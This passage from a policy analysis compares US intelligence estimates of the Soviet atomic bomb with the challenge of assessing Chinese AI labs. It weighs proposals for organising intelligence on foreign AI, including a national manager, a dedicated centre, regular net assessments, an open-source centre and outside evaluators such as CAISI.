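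The new scientific committee could contribute to national estimates but couldn't publish its own studies, so its members tried to have their studies turned into national estimates. Guided missiles didn't get a separate committee until January 1956, when Soviet progress was becoming obvious. In February 1959 the agencies restored a committee much like the one they had abolished. Weber writes that reversing the 1952 decision took more of his office's energy over five years than any other issue.

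### Where AI differs from the bomb

The Soviet bomb was a single state project, and analysts knew which ministry ran it. In China, dozens of companies build strong AI models. The most important one may change within a year, so a committee organised around one company could soon be tracking the wrong one.

Much more of the work on AI is public than was the case with the Soviet atomic programme. American analysts in 1948 had almost nothing to read about Soviet reactors, but anyone could read DeepSeek's papers and test its models before officials in Washington took notice.

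AI also develops faster than the Soviet bomb programme did. The Soviet Union tested a bomb about four years after starting a full-scale programme, so an estimate every six months was reasonable. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2 Thinking in November and K2.5 in January 2026, so a six-monthly estimate of AI could be out of date long before the next one.

The way the agencies divided their work in 1952 would make little sense for AI. They could assign basic physics to the CIA and finished missiles to the Air Force, although even then they argued about everything in between. A language model would be harder to assign because it can be a research result, a commercial product and a hacking tool at the same time.

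Finally, AI development produces nothing like fallout. According to the CIA's overview, the Soviet nuclear programme had "many distinctive observables", and fallout from an open-air test showed other countries that the bomb worked. Satellites can detect signs of a large training run but not what the model has learned, and a lab that keeps its best model private leaves outsiders no comparable evidence to collect. The agencies therefore can't count on a technical system to correct a mistaken estimate of an unreleased model, the way the Air Force's fallout detection corrected the estimate of the Soviet bomb in 1949.

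### What current proposals would change

Several of the current proposals come from *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a January 2025 memo by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, advising the incoming Trump administration. Others would extend to AI practices the government already uses for other subjects. The costs in the table are rough and assume $400,000 a year per specialist, the same rate as the $20 million team of 50.

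| Proposal | Supporters or nearest precedent | Obstacle it would reduce | Obstacle it would leave | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national manager for foreign AI | Congress's mission manager for China | Questions that fall between agencies | Departments that can resist; too few specialists | A few staff, under $2 million a year |
| A dedicated centre | The 1949 Dulles review, for science in general | Specialists scattered among agencies | Access to private labs | $20 million a year for 50 people |
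| Regular comparisons of US and foreign technology | Special Competitive Studies Project | Orders with no document, date or reader | Missing information about unreleased models | $4 million a year for ten people |
| A national open-source centre | Special Competitive Studies Project | Duplicate purchases; low status of public material | Anything labs don't publish | $40 million a year for 100 more staff |
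| A formal role for outside evaluators | The Webster panel; CAISI's place in the AI Action Plan | Analysts who can't judge technical claims | Evidence too secret to show them | Small in money; some risk to sources |

#### A national manager

The table of contents of the House's 2025 intelligence bill lists a section on a mission manager for China (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Congress then put a China manager into law. A separate manager for foreign AI would overlap with that one, since both would be responsible for questions about Chinese labs such as Moonshot. It would be simpler to give the China manager a deputy for AI, who could also cover labs in other countries.

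The chief AI officer in the House bill for 2027 would be a different kind of official. Federal News Network describes the officer as the DNI's main adviser on AI and the leader of efforts to adopt it. Clayton could ask the officer to oversee reporting on foreign labs as well. That would save a salary, but buying and testing software for 18 agencies would probably take up all of the officer's time.

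Machle's experience shows how little a manager can do once the departments object. He had a directive that put the CIA in charge of coordination, and the armed services still got the directive cancelled. A manager for AI would work in ODNI, which is weaker than it was two years ago. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, argues that ODNI has declined in effectiveness, rigour and political neutrality. Clayton's White House job would help the manager for as long as he holds it.

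#### A dedicated centre

The Dulles review made a good argument for a centre. It accepted that the CIA could never employ a leading scientist in every field, but argued that a moderate-sized, high-quality staff could cope if it borrowed others when needed. The same would apply to AI, where putting the government's few specialists in one office would let them check each other's work.

But opening a centre doesn't create specialists. The Office of Scientific Intelligence started in 1949 with 100 posts, only about half of them filled, and Machle had to lower his standards to fill more. When the Korean War brought money for expansion, the office received more posts than it could recruit and train people to fill. A new AI centre with 50 posts could have the same trouble. It would make more sense to start with ten good people and add others as they become available.

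Moving those ten people would also harm the agencies they left. An engineer at the NSA can walk down the corridor and ask a collector to look for an electricity contract, but from a centre in another building she might have to send a formal request. Temporary postings would reduce the harm, as long as agencies sent people they would find hard to spare.

#### Regular comparisons

The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the National Intelligence Council and an ODNI office for economic security and emerging technology to write regular "net assessments", which compare American and foreign abilities. The assessments would draw on private companies in the United States and allied countries, and the DNI would brief Congress and the public on them every year. The proposal therefore specifies a report covering foreign AI, a deadline and an audience, none of which appear in the public text of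 NSPM-11.

The American half of the comparison may be harder to organise. Intelligence agencies can't simply collect information on unreleased models at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the companies would have to volunteer it, and they might reasonably worry that a public briefing would reveal their plans. Comparing only released models would avoid this problem, but CAISI already does that without secret information.

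An annual assessment would also be too slow for AI, and the council is understaffed. A short update every three months, with a longer paper once a year, might work better. The public version would add to the political pressure on analysts.

The atomic committee's record shows that a schedule alone doesn't make analysts reconsider. Each assessment of Chinese AI should therefore list its most important assumptions and the evidence that would overturn them. For example, analysts might write that a lab can't have more than 20,000 advanced chips, and that they would drop this assumption if the lab trained a model that needed 50,000. In 1947 the same exercise would have made the CIA explain what the Soviet Union was doing with 30 tons of calcium a month.

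#### A stronger open-source body

The same memo proposes moving the Open Source Enterprise out of the CIA, adding at least 100 staff and making it a National Open Source Center under the DNI. Agencies would have to buy public data through the centre, so two of them would not pay for the same Chinese company records. The centre's director would report directly to the DNI, giving an analyst who noticed the next DeepSeek paper a better chance of getting it to a senior official.

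However, the memo would also give the centre day-to-day coverage of subjects that receive little secret collection, such as politics in small countries, migration and climate change. Staff who are good at following foreign newspapers may not be able to judge a paper on AI training methods, so the government would have to reserve some of the new posts for people who can, and ten would be enough to start with.

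Moving the office would also take time. The CIA would probably resist losing it, as the armed services resisted in 1951, and ODNI has spent two years sending people back to their home agencies. Congress could get some of the benefit sooner by requiring agencies to share the data they buy and by funding a few technical readers in the Open Source Enterprise where it is now.

#### Outside evaluators

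The memo proposes that the National Intelligence Council keep a library of good unclassified studies by vetted outsiders and deliver them to the president alongside secret intelligence. An Epoch AI study of Huawei's data centres, for example, could then reach the president without an agency repeating the work. The web version, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community*, also proposes two- to five-year contracts for outside researchers, who would keep their clearances afterwards and could still give advice. The organisation also wants a standing council of university and industry experts to advise intelligence leaders on technology.

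The CIA's experience suggests that a council of famous people would help less than the library or the contracts. In 1951 it recruited a group of eminent scientists around Boston, including the men who became the first three presidential science advisers. They were busy, and after long briefings on complicated subjects they had two or three hours to comment on thin evidence. Weber concludes that the group's main benefit was good public relations, and it last met in 1959. The Webster panel, which had the narrower job of checking particular estimates, was still working when he finished his history.

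CAISI could have a similarly narrow job. Before a Chinese lab releases a model, CIA or NSA analysts could record how well they expect it to do on tests that CAISI plans to run. CAISI would test the model after its release, and ODNI would compare the scores with the forecast. Over a few releases, officials would learn whether secret information made the forecasts more accurate than those of outside researchers. Most of CAISI's testers wouldn't need to see that information. The arrangement depends on labs continuing to publish their weights and on Commerce agreeing to do the work.

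American companies voluntarily give CAISI access to unreleased models, and foreign governments use its results. Both might trust it less if it seemed to be part of the intelligence agencies. CAISI could limit this risk by continuing to publish its scores and methods and leaving the comparison with secret forecasts to ODNI.

#### More clearances at Commerce

The memo would also strengthen the Commerce Department's own intelligence office and require more staff at the export-control bureau to hold security clearances, so that they could shape what the agencies collect. This smaller change may be more useful than most of the new offices. An official with a clearance could tell an analyst early on that a count of a lab's chips wouldn't answer the official's question, instead of finding out months later. Background checks take time and money, and a clearance wouldn't let an official make the NSA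 find a linguist. But the change wouldn't take authority from any intelligence agency, so none of them would have much reason to oppose it.
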